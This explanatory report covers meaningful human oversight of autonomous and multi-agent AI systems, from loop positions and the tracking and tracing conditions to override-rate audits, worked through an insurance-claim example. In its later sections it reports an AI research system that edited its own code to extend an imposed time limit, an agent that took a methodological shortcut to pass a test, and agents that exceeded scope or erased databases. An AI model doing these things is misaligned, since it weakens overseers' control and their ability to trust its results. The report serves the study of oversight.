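# Meaningful human oversight of autonomous and multi-agent AI systems

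## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) describes it as a deliberate and often explicitly assigned activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and outputs and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Overseers of older systems usually had a single output to judge, such as a prediction or a risk score. AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves and hand work to one another, which makes oversight harder and the terms used to describe it less reliable.

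### Agents, and one small claim

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out using software tools. It has four main parts. The model, usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text), works out the next step. Tools are other programs the model can use, such as a customer database, an email service or a payment system. Memory stores what happened earlier so that later steps can use it. Permissions set what the agent may access and what it may do there.

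*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) splits permissions further, into rights to read data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. It also distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. This distinction is useful to an overseer because a wrong figure in a draft does no harm until a later step turns it into a payment or a letter.

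Suppose a dishwasher leaks and a customer claims 600 euros from their insurer for a ruined kitchen floor. An intake agent reads the customer's message and photographs and opens a file. A coverage agent looks up the policy and finds that it covers water damage after the customer pays the first 150 euros. A third agent compares the repair quote with usual prices, and a fourth searches for signs of fraud, such as a photograph that already appeared in an older claim. A payment agent then sends 450 euros and writes to the customer. Another agent, the orchestrator, hands out these tasks and collects the results.

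This is a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents pass work or messages to one another, within one firm or between firms. The repair quote, for example, might have come from an agent at the repair company. When no person decides anything between the customer's message and the payment, the industry calls this straight-through processing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes handover failures in which one agent does not supply or request information that is needed. If the customer mentioned that the flat had stood empty all winter, and the intake agent left this out of its summary, the coverage agent would not check whether the policy covers an empty flat and would report no problem.

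### In, on and over the loop

People commonly oversee such a process in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. With a human over the loop, people set goals and limits and review results in aggregate. These arrangements differ as follows when applied to the kitchen floor.

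| Position | What the person sees | When they can act | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | This claim, with the proposed payment of 450 euros | Before the money leaves | The customer gets no money |
| On the loop | A running list of claims, with alerts | While the system works, until the payment is final | The customer gets the 450 euros |
| Over the loop | Totals, samples and trends across thousands of claims | Beforehand, by setting limits, and afterwards, by changing them | Claims go on being paid under the old limits |

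The last column matters most. If a person in the loop neglects the job, a backlog builds up, and customers and managers soon notice. Neglect by a person on the loop has no visible effect, because incorrect payments go out in the same way as correct ones.

Review over the loop has a different drawback, which is that it happens after the user has received the output. In a study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed the conversation logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 students were using. Each tutor was to comment on at least five conversations a week. Their comments could not correct an answer a student had already received and could only improve later conversations. Even those improvements were slow, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments first, and the team used them to update the assistant only once during the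 three months.

Most real processes mix these positions. An insurer might let small payments go through by default but send every proposed refusal to a claims handler. Sending refusals to the handler is a form of escalation, in which an AI system passes a case to a person under a stated rule. The handler is then in the loop for refusals and, at best, on the loop for payments. A label like "human in the loop" therefore applies to a particular decision and is not very informative when applied to a whole claims department.

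### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate traditions, and each gave the human a different job.

The oldest is the control of aircraft and industrial plants. In control engineering, a loop is a cycle of measurement and correction: an instrument measures the state of the machine, a person or device compares the reading with the target and adjusts a valve or a rudder, and the instrument measures again. A pilot who watches a dial and moves a lever is literally part of that loop. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases and places the attempt to model the whole closed loop, including the human operator, in the second.

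Computers then took over more of the moment-to-moment adjustment and left people to supervise. *Human control of AI systems* breaks the supervisor's role into five steps: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, yet still expect a human to take over in abnormal conditions. The picture of the overseer as someone who notices trouble and prevents harm comes from this tradition.

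In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human's job is to authorise the use of force. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon selects a target and waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if it will fire unless they stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that these terms have an especially long history in this debate because the difference bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful.

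In machine learning, the phrase took on a third meaning, in which the human teaches the system. In active learning, a system in training repeatedly selects the examples it is most uncertain about for a person to label. That person may never see the finished product and has no say in how it affects people.

An agent's user can end up doing all three jobs. A claims handler asked to approve the 450 euros is expected to stop the payment if it is mistaken and authorise it if it is correct, and the developer may later use the decision as training data. A single approval button is unlikely to serve all three purposes well.

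The phrase "human in the loop" has come to cover nearly opposite arrangements. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use it only for systems in which the AI drives the process and calls on people selectively. They prefer the term "AI in the loop" when a person makes the decisions and the AI only advises. Many lawyers would call this second arrangement the model example of a human in the loop.

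*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human oversight using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is an idealised computer that can put questions to an outside source. Here the human is that source. At one extreme, the machine computes its answer with no real need of the human, who only monitors it. In the middle, the machine asks the human a single question, and the reply determines the outcome. At the other extreme, the machine consults the human repeatedly, and each reply can change what it does next. These set-ups can differ greatly in safety and legal compliance, though a company could describe any of them with the same phrase.

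### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had tried to measure the human's share long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces, it runs roughly like this:

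- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At level 7 it acts and then informs the human.
- At levels 8 and 9 it informs the human only on request, then only if it decides to.
- At level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether.

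The scale was influential for a long time. The US Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, built its levels of self-driving on the same one-dimensional pattern. Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about this influence. Shneiderman quotes his remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleague expected.

Shneiderman objects that putting human control and automation on a single line means every gain in automation must reduce human control. He proposes two separate axes. A modern camera automates a great deal, and its owner still feels in charge of the picture, while an airbag leaves no time for anyone to intervene and depends on careful design and testing beforehand. This is a design argument supported by examples, and it does not show that a claims department can have high levels of both automation and human control. It does suggest that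 the amount of automation alone is a poor guide to how much control people keep.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux find a different fault in the scale. It treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more step, although the human's role changes in kind. At level 5, a handler must approve the 450 euros before they are paid, while at level 6 the money goes out in an hour unless the handler objects.

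A person's role in overseeing an AI system can be defined by what would happen without them. A person is in the loop, or *constitutive* of the decision, when the process cannot produce any effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or *corrective*, when the process produces outputs by default but the person could intervene to prevent, change or override them. A compulsory signature therefore puts a person in the loop, even if they sign routinely.

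Timing matters only within the corrective role. Someone in that role can watch in real time, review logs afterwards, or set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. This report calls the last two together a human over the loop. Elapsed time doesn't reliably show which kind of oversight is taking place. If the insurer holds a day's payments until a supervisor has looked through the batch, the supervisor can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux count this as real-time review with a delay.

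They place oversight entirely in the corrective group. Overseeing a process means supervising something already running, and a person the process cannot run without is part of it and may need overseeing too. On their account, an overseer can correct the AI system, the screen an approving employee works from, the employee, the organisation around them, or the decision before it takes effect.

Position alone does not make someone an overseer, however. Baum and Laux also require systematic preparation and a real ability to monitor and intervene, enough to reduce the system's risks substantially. A prepared overseer who watches a claim and rightly leaves it alone has still done the job, because they would have challenged a bad payment.

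Much of this depends on definition, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that they are proposing a usage rather than surveying existing ones. The obvious objection is that a conscientious handler may read every file before approving it and catch real errors, to which they reply that she is both part of the process and its overseer. They accept that this is sometimes the only practical arrangement, but they see it as a source of conflict because the process can't continue without her signature, and her familiarity with it can erode the distance that a check requires. They suggest having someone independent review patterns across many decisions, and building software that shows where her judgment departs from a separate benchmark.

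The distinction means that the existence of an approval step is not evidence that anyone is overseeing the system. Approval steps can still be useful because nothing happens while the person is away, which may be exactly what an insurer wants before it refuses a large claim.

Laws and firms often treat oversight as a matter of having a person present. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take this to mean that a person must take part in the decision. On that reading, a clerk who approves everything could meet the requirement. Baum and Laux think that a well-designed corrective arrangement of the kind that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for may protect people better. Mitchell and colleagues find the same emphasis on presence outside the law: governance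 frameworks call for a human to make the final decision, and developers build agents that stop and ask their users for permission. This approach probably appeals partly because an approval button is easy to build and records who gave the approval, while an overseer's readiness to intervene is much harder to document.

### The cost of looking

Having a person approve every action can also take as much time as the agents save. Suppose the agents take forty steps to settle the claim for the kitchen floor, and a handler needs thirty seconds to check each one. The checks take twenty minutes. An experienced handler could perhaps have settled the claim in that time without any agents, so the insurer would have little reason to use them. Cheng and Cheng write that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, while too little oversight raises the risk of wrong or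 unsafe actions. If nobody reviews either the agents' actions or their results, the insurer has no overseer, even if an employee holds that title.

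## When is oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome. It is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes, as when an employee reviews every case but has no influence on the results. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and designers have tried to work out what meaningful oversight requires, and their accounts sometimes disagree about whether a given arrangement qualifies.

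Suppose the claim for the kitchen floor had gone differently. The customer wrote that the flat stood empty until January and that she was at home when the dishwasher leaked in March. The intake agent's summary recorded only that the flat was unoccupied over the winter. The coverage agent then found a clause excluding leaks in unoccupied homes and drafted a refusal. A claims handler sees the summary, the clause and the draft letter, with one button to confirm the refusal and another to return it. Her workload leaves her about 30 seconds per case. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, and the customer's own message is two clicks away.

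### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, 2018) observed that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and built one from the philosophy of moral responsibility. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements to systems of people and machines.

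Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They took the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so a run of correct answers doesn't establish tracking.

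The relevant reason in the refused claim is that an insurer should refuse only what the policy excludes. The flat was occupied at the time of the leak, but the agents still drafted a refusal. If the coverage agent reacts to the word "unoccupied" wherever it appears, the system fails the tracking condition even on claims where refusal is correct. The handler is also part of the system, so she could correct this by reading the original message, but she will rarely do so in 30 seconds.

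The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The person need not be present when the system acts, just as a drunk driver can be responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink.

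Tracing fails when knowledge and accountability belong to different people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the difficult decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Much the same could happen with the refusal. The developer knows that summaries sometimes lose dates but counts on the handler to check them, while the handler knows that her name is on the letter but trusts the summaries. The result is a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*).

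This account permits control from a distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A head of claims could satisfy the tracing condition with no handler in the process by testing the agents, knowing how often their summaries lose details and accepting responsibility for relying on them.

Meaningful control can also serve bad aims. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is culpable because she controls it. By the same reasoning, an insurer that tuned its AI agents to refuse doubtful claims could have meaningful control over many unfair refusals.

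### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
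- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course open to her and follow it through, which requires attention and a clear head.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the other interests involved.

If a returned claim goes back to the same agents, and they draft the same refusal from the same summary, the handler's return button only appears to give her causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that malfunctions.

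The lack of epistemic access is the clearer failure, because the handler can't know that the refusal is wrong without the customer's message. Time is not a separate condition in this account, but Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has only a few seconds to react can be prevented from knowing enough. If she has only a split second to override an output, she may also lose causal power.

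A handler's self-control is doubtful after several hundred near-identical cases, and her intentions will depend partly on her employer. Sterz and colleagues describe role conflicts, in which one person must both use the system to get work done and guard against its faults. A handler with a daily quota has this conflict. They also warn that people who must file a report after every override may leave an output unchanged because they expect trouble justifying the change.

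The first three conditions also make up their definition of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The handler lacks epistemic access, so she isn't morally responsible for failing to stop this refusal, regardless of her job description.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, wrote specifically about AI agents, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They list four components of effective oversight:

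- *Knowledge* of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation* of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- *Control* over how it works, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- *Intervention*, which means pausing, redirecting or undoing its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. Passi and Singh found that builders nevertheless tend to emphasise intervention. The handler's screen has the same emphasis. She can reject the refusal, but she doesn't know that summaries lose dates and can't easily see that this one did.

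Their idea of control also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the handler staying alert. The insurer could require the intake agent to quote the customer's own words for any fact that might lead to a refusal. Passi and Singh assign much of this work to developers and deployers. They think deployers should specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest an output, and give those people time and training for the task instead of adding it to a full workload.

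### Where the accounts differ

| Account | What it assesses | Verdict on the 30-second refusal | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The whole system of people and machines | No meaningful control: the refusal ignores a decisive fact, and nobody both knows the agents' limits and answers for them | Agents that respond to the relevant facts, and a manager who understands their limits and answers for the results |
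| Sterz and colleagues | The individual overseer | Ineffective: she cannot learn enough in the time she has | The original message, more time, and a return button that leads to a fresh decision |
| Passi and Singh | The conditions that developers and deployers create | Nominal: she can intervene but lacks the knowledge and observation to do it well | Visible steps, known types of failure and limits set beforehand |

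On all three accounts, a person's presence is not enough for meaningful oversight, and the handler's confirmation is inadequate. The accounts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement a little less impressive. Sterz and colleagues also take their idea of self-control from Fischer and Ravizza, and their list overlaps with Passi and Singh's. Epistemic access covers roughly what Passi and Singh divide into knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and intervention.

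Passi and Singh's four components don't include fitting intentions, and a welfare scandal in Australia shows why that condition matters. Between 2016 and 2019, a system known as Robodebt compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, judged that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. But many processed the notices without proper review because management set targets for volume. Passi and Singh do ask deployers to create better accountability structures, but someone checking only for the four components could have missed the problem.

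Overseers' intentions matter particularly at an insurer, because it saves money on every refusal. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. That seems a weak remedy where the employer's targets conflict with good oversight.

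The accounts also differ if the insurer removes the handler and has the head of claims review samples each month. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find meaningful control, provided the agents track the right reasons. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the head of claims might be effective at reducing the risk of future wrongful refusals, but she could not stop this one before the letter went out. Tracing is therefore a good way to check whether anyone in an organisation understands and answers for a system, but it gives a particular customer little assurance.

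### Green's objection to oversight requirements

A legislator might respond by requiring meaningful oversight. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and argues that such requirements can make matters worse. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten texts on two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States.

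Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, the policies assume that people can do this, although in his reading the vast majority of research suggests that they cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Second, because of that mistaken assumption, the policies legitimise flawed systems. If a law restricts automated decisions, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person to the process. The algorithm is still faulty but now appears to have a safeguard. If it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

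An insurer could do the same by adding the 30-second confirmation and then treating its refusals as human decisions. It might also test the agents less thoroughly because it assumes handlers will catch mistakes. The EDPS describes this pattern in IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations, and some patients received potentially harmful treatment.

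Green's argument is narrower than his title suggests. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies most directly to the handler and much less to someone who sets limits or studies aggregate results. Sterz and colleagues also find the evidence more mixed than Green does. They cite cases in which human operators identified errors by automated systems, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective.

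Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide empirical evidence that any proposed form of human oversight works. Without sufficient evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm in that process. The justification would then need public review and approval. Green opposes both abandoning human oversight and banning government algorithms altogether.

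This is a better rule than requiring someone to be present, because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. But handlers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual, and a developer may change the agents after the trial ends. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues therefore say in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, that organisations can achieve effective oversight only through repeated evaluation. Green's second stage also relies on democratic review, which has no obvious equivalent inside a private insurer.

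### The moral crumple zone

If the customer complains about the refusal, an investigator will find that a handler confirmed it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2016) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. They take the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

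Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) treats Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example of the idea it sets out. In 2009 the aircraft flew into a storm on its way from Brazil to France, and ice crystals formed on its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors and received much of the blame. Elish draws attention to the role the automation had created for them, which required them to take over an emergency at the last minute, a task people do badly.

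The concept doesn't always clear the operator, who can be at fault and still take more of the blame than they deserve. MIT Technology Review compares Flight 447 with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers kept watching the road.

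A responsibility gap, where nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, can occur together with a moral crumple zone, where someone gets the blame anyway. In an experiment with a simulated role of this sort, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. These findings concern how people perceived their own role, so they can't establish who was responsible, but they fit Sterz and colleagues' account. A handler may likewise feel that the refusal was never really her decision, while the customer and the regulator see her name on it.

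### What an outsider could check

An insurer that wants to prove its oversight is real will probably first cite the override rate, the share of the agents' decisions that handlers overturn. A low rate could mean that the agents are nearly always right, but it could equally mean that the handlers have stopped checking or are afraid to object. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019, and advisers had the formal authority to change its classifications. The EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An auditor could learn almost nothing about the algorithm's accuracy from a low override rate in such an office.

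Some arithmetic makes the problem plain. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong refusals that handlers overturn, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn. Then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The insurer observes one number, which depends on three unknowns. Three invented insurers, each with 1,000 drafted refusals, could report the same rate:

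| Insurer | Wrong refusals drafted | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% |

Handlers at insurer A catch every error, those at insurer B miss 80 wrongful refusals, and those at insurer C do more harm than good. A high override rate is not reassuring on its own either, because people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, as Sterz and colleagues note.

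Langer and colleagues propose a wider set of measures, including whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, how long a problem takes to resolve, and how the system performs with and without oversight. None of these comes with a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, and the seminar's legal group concluded that any threshold requires a normative judgment. Even so, an auditor could learn a good deal about the 30-second refusal from a few observable tests:

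- Do handlers ever overturn a refusal? If they have confirmed thousands in a row, the auditor should find out whether they are able and allowed to do anything else.
- Were the overturned refusals wrong, and how many wrong ones did handlers confirm? To estimate this, experienced staff can decide a random sample of both groups afresh, from the original documents and without seeing the agents' draft.
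- Could anyone have stopped the refusal in time? The auditor can compare how long a person needs to find the error with how long they had before the letter went out.
- Did the handler look at the evidence that would have revealed the mistake? Access logs can show whether she opened the customer's message, though not whether she understood it.
- What happened after an override? A claim that comes back with the same refusal, or a handler who misses her target because she returned it, suggests that the option is not a real one.
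- Who knows how the agents tend to fail and also answers for the refusals? If the insurer can only name two different people, it has the gap that the tracing condition exists to prevent.

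## What changes when an AI system acts over many steps?

An older fraud model reads a claim and returns a single risk score, such as 0.82. The score changes nothing by itself, and a claims handler who disagrees can ignore it. An agent working on the same claim reads the file, queries the policy database, writes to the customer and issues a payment. By the time the handler sees the result, the customer may already have the letter and the money.

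In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) say a language model becomes a consequential agent when the surrounding software lets its outputs change something in the outside world. They analyse the model together with that software, the environment it acts in and whoever delegates authority to it, because a capable model may have no authority to act and a weak one may hold broad credentials. An insurer therefore can't tell from the model's quality alone how much supervision an agent needs. A mediocre model with access to the payment system may need more supervision than an excellent one that only drafts letters.

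People who use agents delegate actions and also some discretion, Passi and Singh's term for the choice of procedure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using a model to read the transcripts and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

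### The goal-plan-execution gap

Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. An agent turns a goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step.

An AI agent may misread the goal and then carry out every later step competently. Suppose a manager tells an agent to close all claims that have waited more than 30 days. She wants decisions on them, but the agent marks them as closed and archives the files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason they gave for stepping in, reported by 65%, was that an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for.

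An agent can also execute a sound plan badly. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, such as labelling each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The agent has to calculate the leg's speed, smooth the result, apply a cutoff and keep only the periods when the fly is walking. Some of the data pass between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks this difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. A similar mistake with dates in a claims file could place a leak one day outside the period of cover.

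Finally, a result can look correct because the agent took a shortcut that happened to work. Another task in the laboratory was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. One agent used a single fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent all the others. That fly's speeds were close to the group's by chance, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

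Some shortcuts bypass a restriction. In 2024, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Small errors have more chances to cause damage in a long task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, all 40 steps of a task will be right about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and all 200 steps of a longer one about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). These figures are only an illustration, because real agents correct some of their mistakes and many steps matter little. But they show why a low error rate per step is weak evidence that a whole run will go well.

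### When a question is only a notification

Suppose the claims agents send a refusal letter at 10:00 and ask a handler at 10:01 whether the refusal is right. Her answer can lead to an apology and a second letter, but it can't stop the customer from reading the first one, and the customer may already have given up on the claim or borrowed money for the repair. The handler could have decided what happened if the agents had asked her before sending the letter, but by 10:01 they are only notifying her, even if the screen still offers the same two buttons.

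Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's own model classified each action without seeing the sequence it belonged to. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the sample, and developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Claims handling produces letters and payments, which are harder to take back. If the kitchen-floor claim takes forty steps and only the letter and the payment are hard to take back, those two make up 5% of the steps.

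Later steps can also make a reversible mistake irreversible. Anyone can correct the intake agent's faulty summary in seconds until the coverage agent relies on it and the letter goes out. The time available to catch an early error therefore depends on when the next irreversible action happens, and a handler reviewing the summary may not know when that is.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Their caution has some basis, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists irreversible errors by coding agents, from deleted files to the erasure of a company's databases.

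### The time a full review takes

The time needed to check every action grows with the length of the run. If an agent takes 200 actions and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the review takes about 67 minutes.

The agent will probably finish much sooner than the reviewer. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. With roughly ten actions per instruction, that is four or five seconds per action. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different samples and one is a median while the other is an average. At that pace, the agent would complete 200 actions in about 15 minutes. A reviewer who started at the same time would have reached about action 45 by then. The insurer could make the agent wait for her, but then the run would take well over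 an hour.

Twenty seconds may also be optimistic, because an action often makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, someone would need half an hour just to read it.

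People don't check every step of an agent's work if they can avoid it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Participants in the user study for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) did not continuously follow the full record of an agent's actions, and often looked for answers to specific questions instead.

### Before, during and after the run

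A person who can't check everything has to choose when to act. Passi and Singh distinguish between *steering* an agent before it runs, *monitoring* it while it runs and *auditing* its work afterwards.

Steering includes setting limits, such as which files the agent may open or how much it may spend, and giving guidance, such as background information or corrections to its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found that they did both. Steering is the best opportunity to catch a misread goal because the agent can present its plan before it acts, and users of Claude Code reject plans more often than single actions.

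The weakness of steering is that someone has to anticipate the problem. The laboratory team argued about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. Minimal instructions gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while maximal ones added intermediate steps and ready-made code. In one small experiment the agent did a little worse with minimal instructions, but the maximal version cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, also worried that very detailed instructions could give away the solution, and the agent would get credit for work the scientists had done. An insurer has a similar choice. If its staff must spell out every exception for every claim, they do much of the work they wanted to delegate. A limit is also useful only if the agent can't alter it, as the AI Scientist's time limit shows.

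Monitoring can catch a problem in time to stop it, provided the overseer knows what to look for. To check the leg-movement task, Ryo used a graph with one line for each leg, left and right. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something earlier has gone wrong. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs. A claims handler could do a similar check if her screen showed the customer's own dates next to those in the agents' summary.

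However, Ryo's graph would not reveal the one-frame error, because the lines still alternate when every label is slightly out of place. The fieldwork also offers limited evidence about live monitoring, because the laboratory team ran agents under set conditions and examined the results later instead of watching continuously. The graph shows what a good cue looks like, but not whether a busy person would notice it during a run.

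Agents can make monitoring easier by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The company cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent also needs some reason to doubt its work before it asks, and it has none if it has shifted every label by one frame without triggering an error message. Many users would accept fewer stops. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

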